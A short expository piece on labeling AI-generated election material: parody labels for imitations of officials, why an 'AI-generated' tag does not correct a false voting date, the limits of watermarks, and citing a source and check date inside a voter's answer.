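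A label such as "This is a parody, and the governor did not record it" can turn impersonation into open imitation if every listener hears it. But people can remove the label, and those most likely to leave it in place never meant to fool anyone. Labels are therefore most useful for satire, teaching and campaign material from honest users, and they can't justify making an imitation that the assistant would otherwise refuse.

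An assistant that imitates an official should label the result as not coming from that official. "AI-generated" is not enough, because it would also be true of a message that a governor's own staff made with the same tool. In a parody clip of the governor, the assistant could place "Parody, not the governor" across the middle of the picture and repeat it in the audio, so that even a short excerpt carries the label.

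Marking a notice as AI-generated doesn't correct a false voting date. If a poster labeled "AI-generated" also has the words "Vote on Wednesday", a reader who trusts AI may still believe the date. A hidden watermark might later help investigators connect a batch of notices to one company's model, but the companies' watermarks don't identify the user, and the election may be over by then.

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a registration deadline already knows that AI wrote the answer. It is more useful to mark a factual answer with its source and date, which a voter can check without an AI detector.

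When people forward an answer to relatives, a citation icon or banner beside it may not be copied with the text, so the assistant should put the essential parts of these marks in the sentence itself, such as "According to the Secretary of State's registration page, checked October 15, the online deadline is October 19." A cousin who reads that in a group chat on October 18 can see which office to ask and that the information is three days old. The sentence should also include the page's address so the cousin can look up the deadline, because a dishonest user can just as easily put an official's name in front of a false date.
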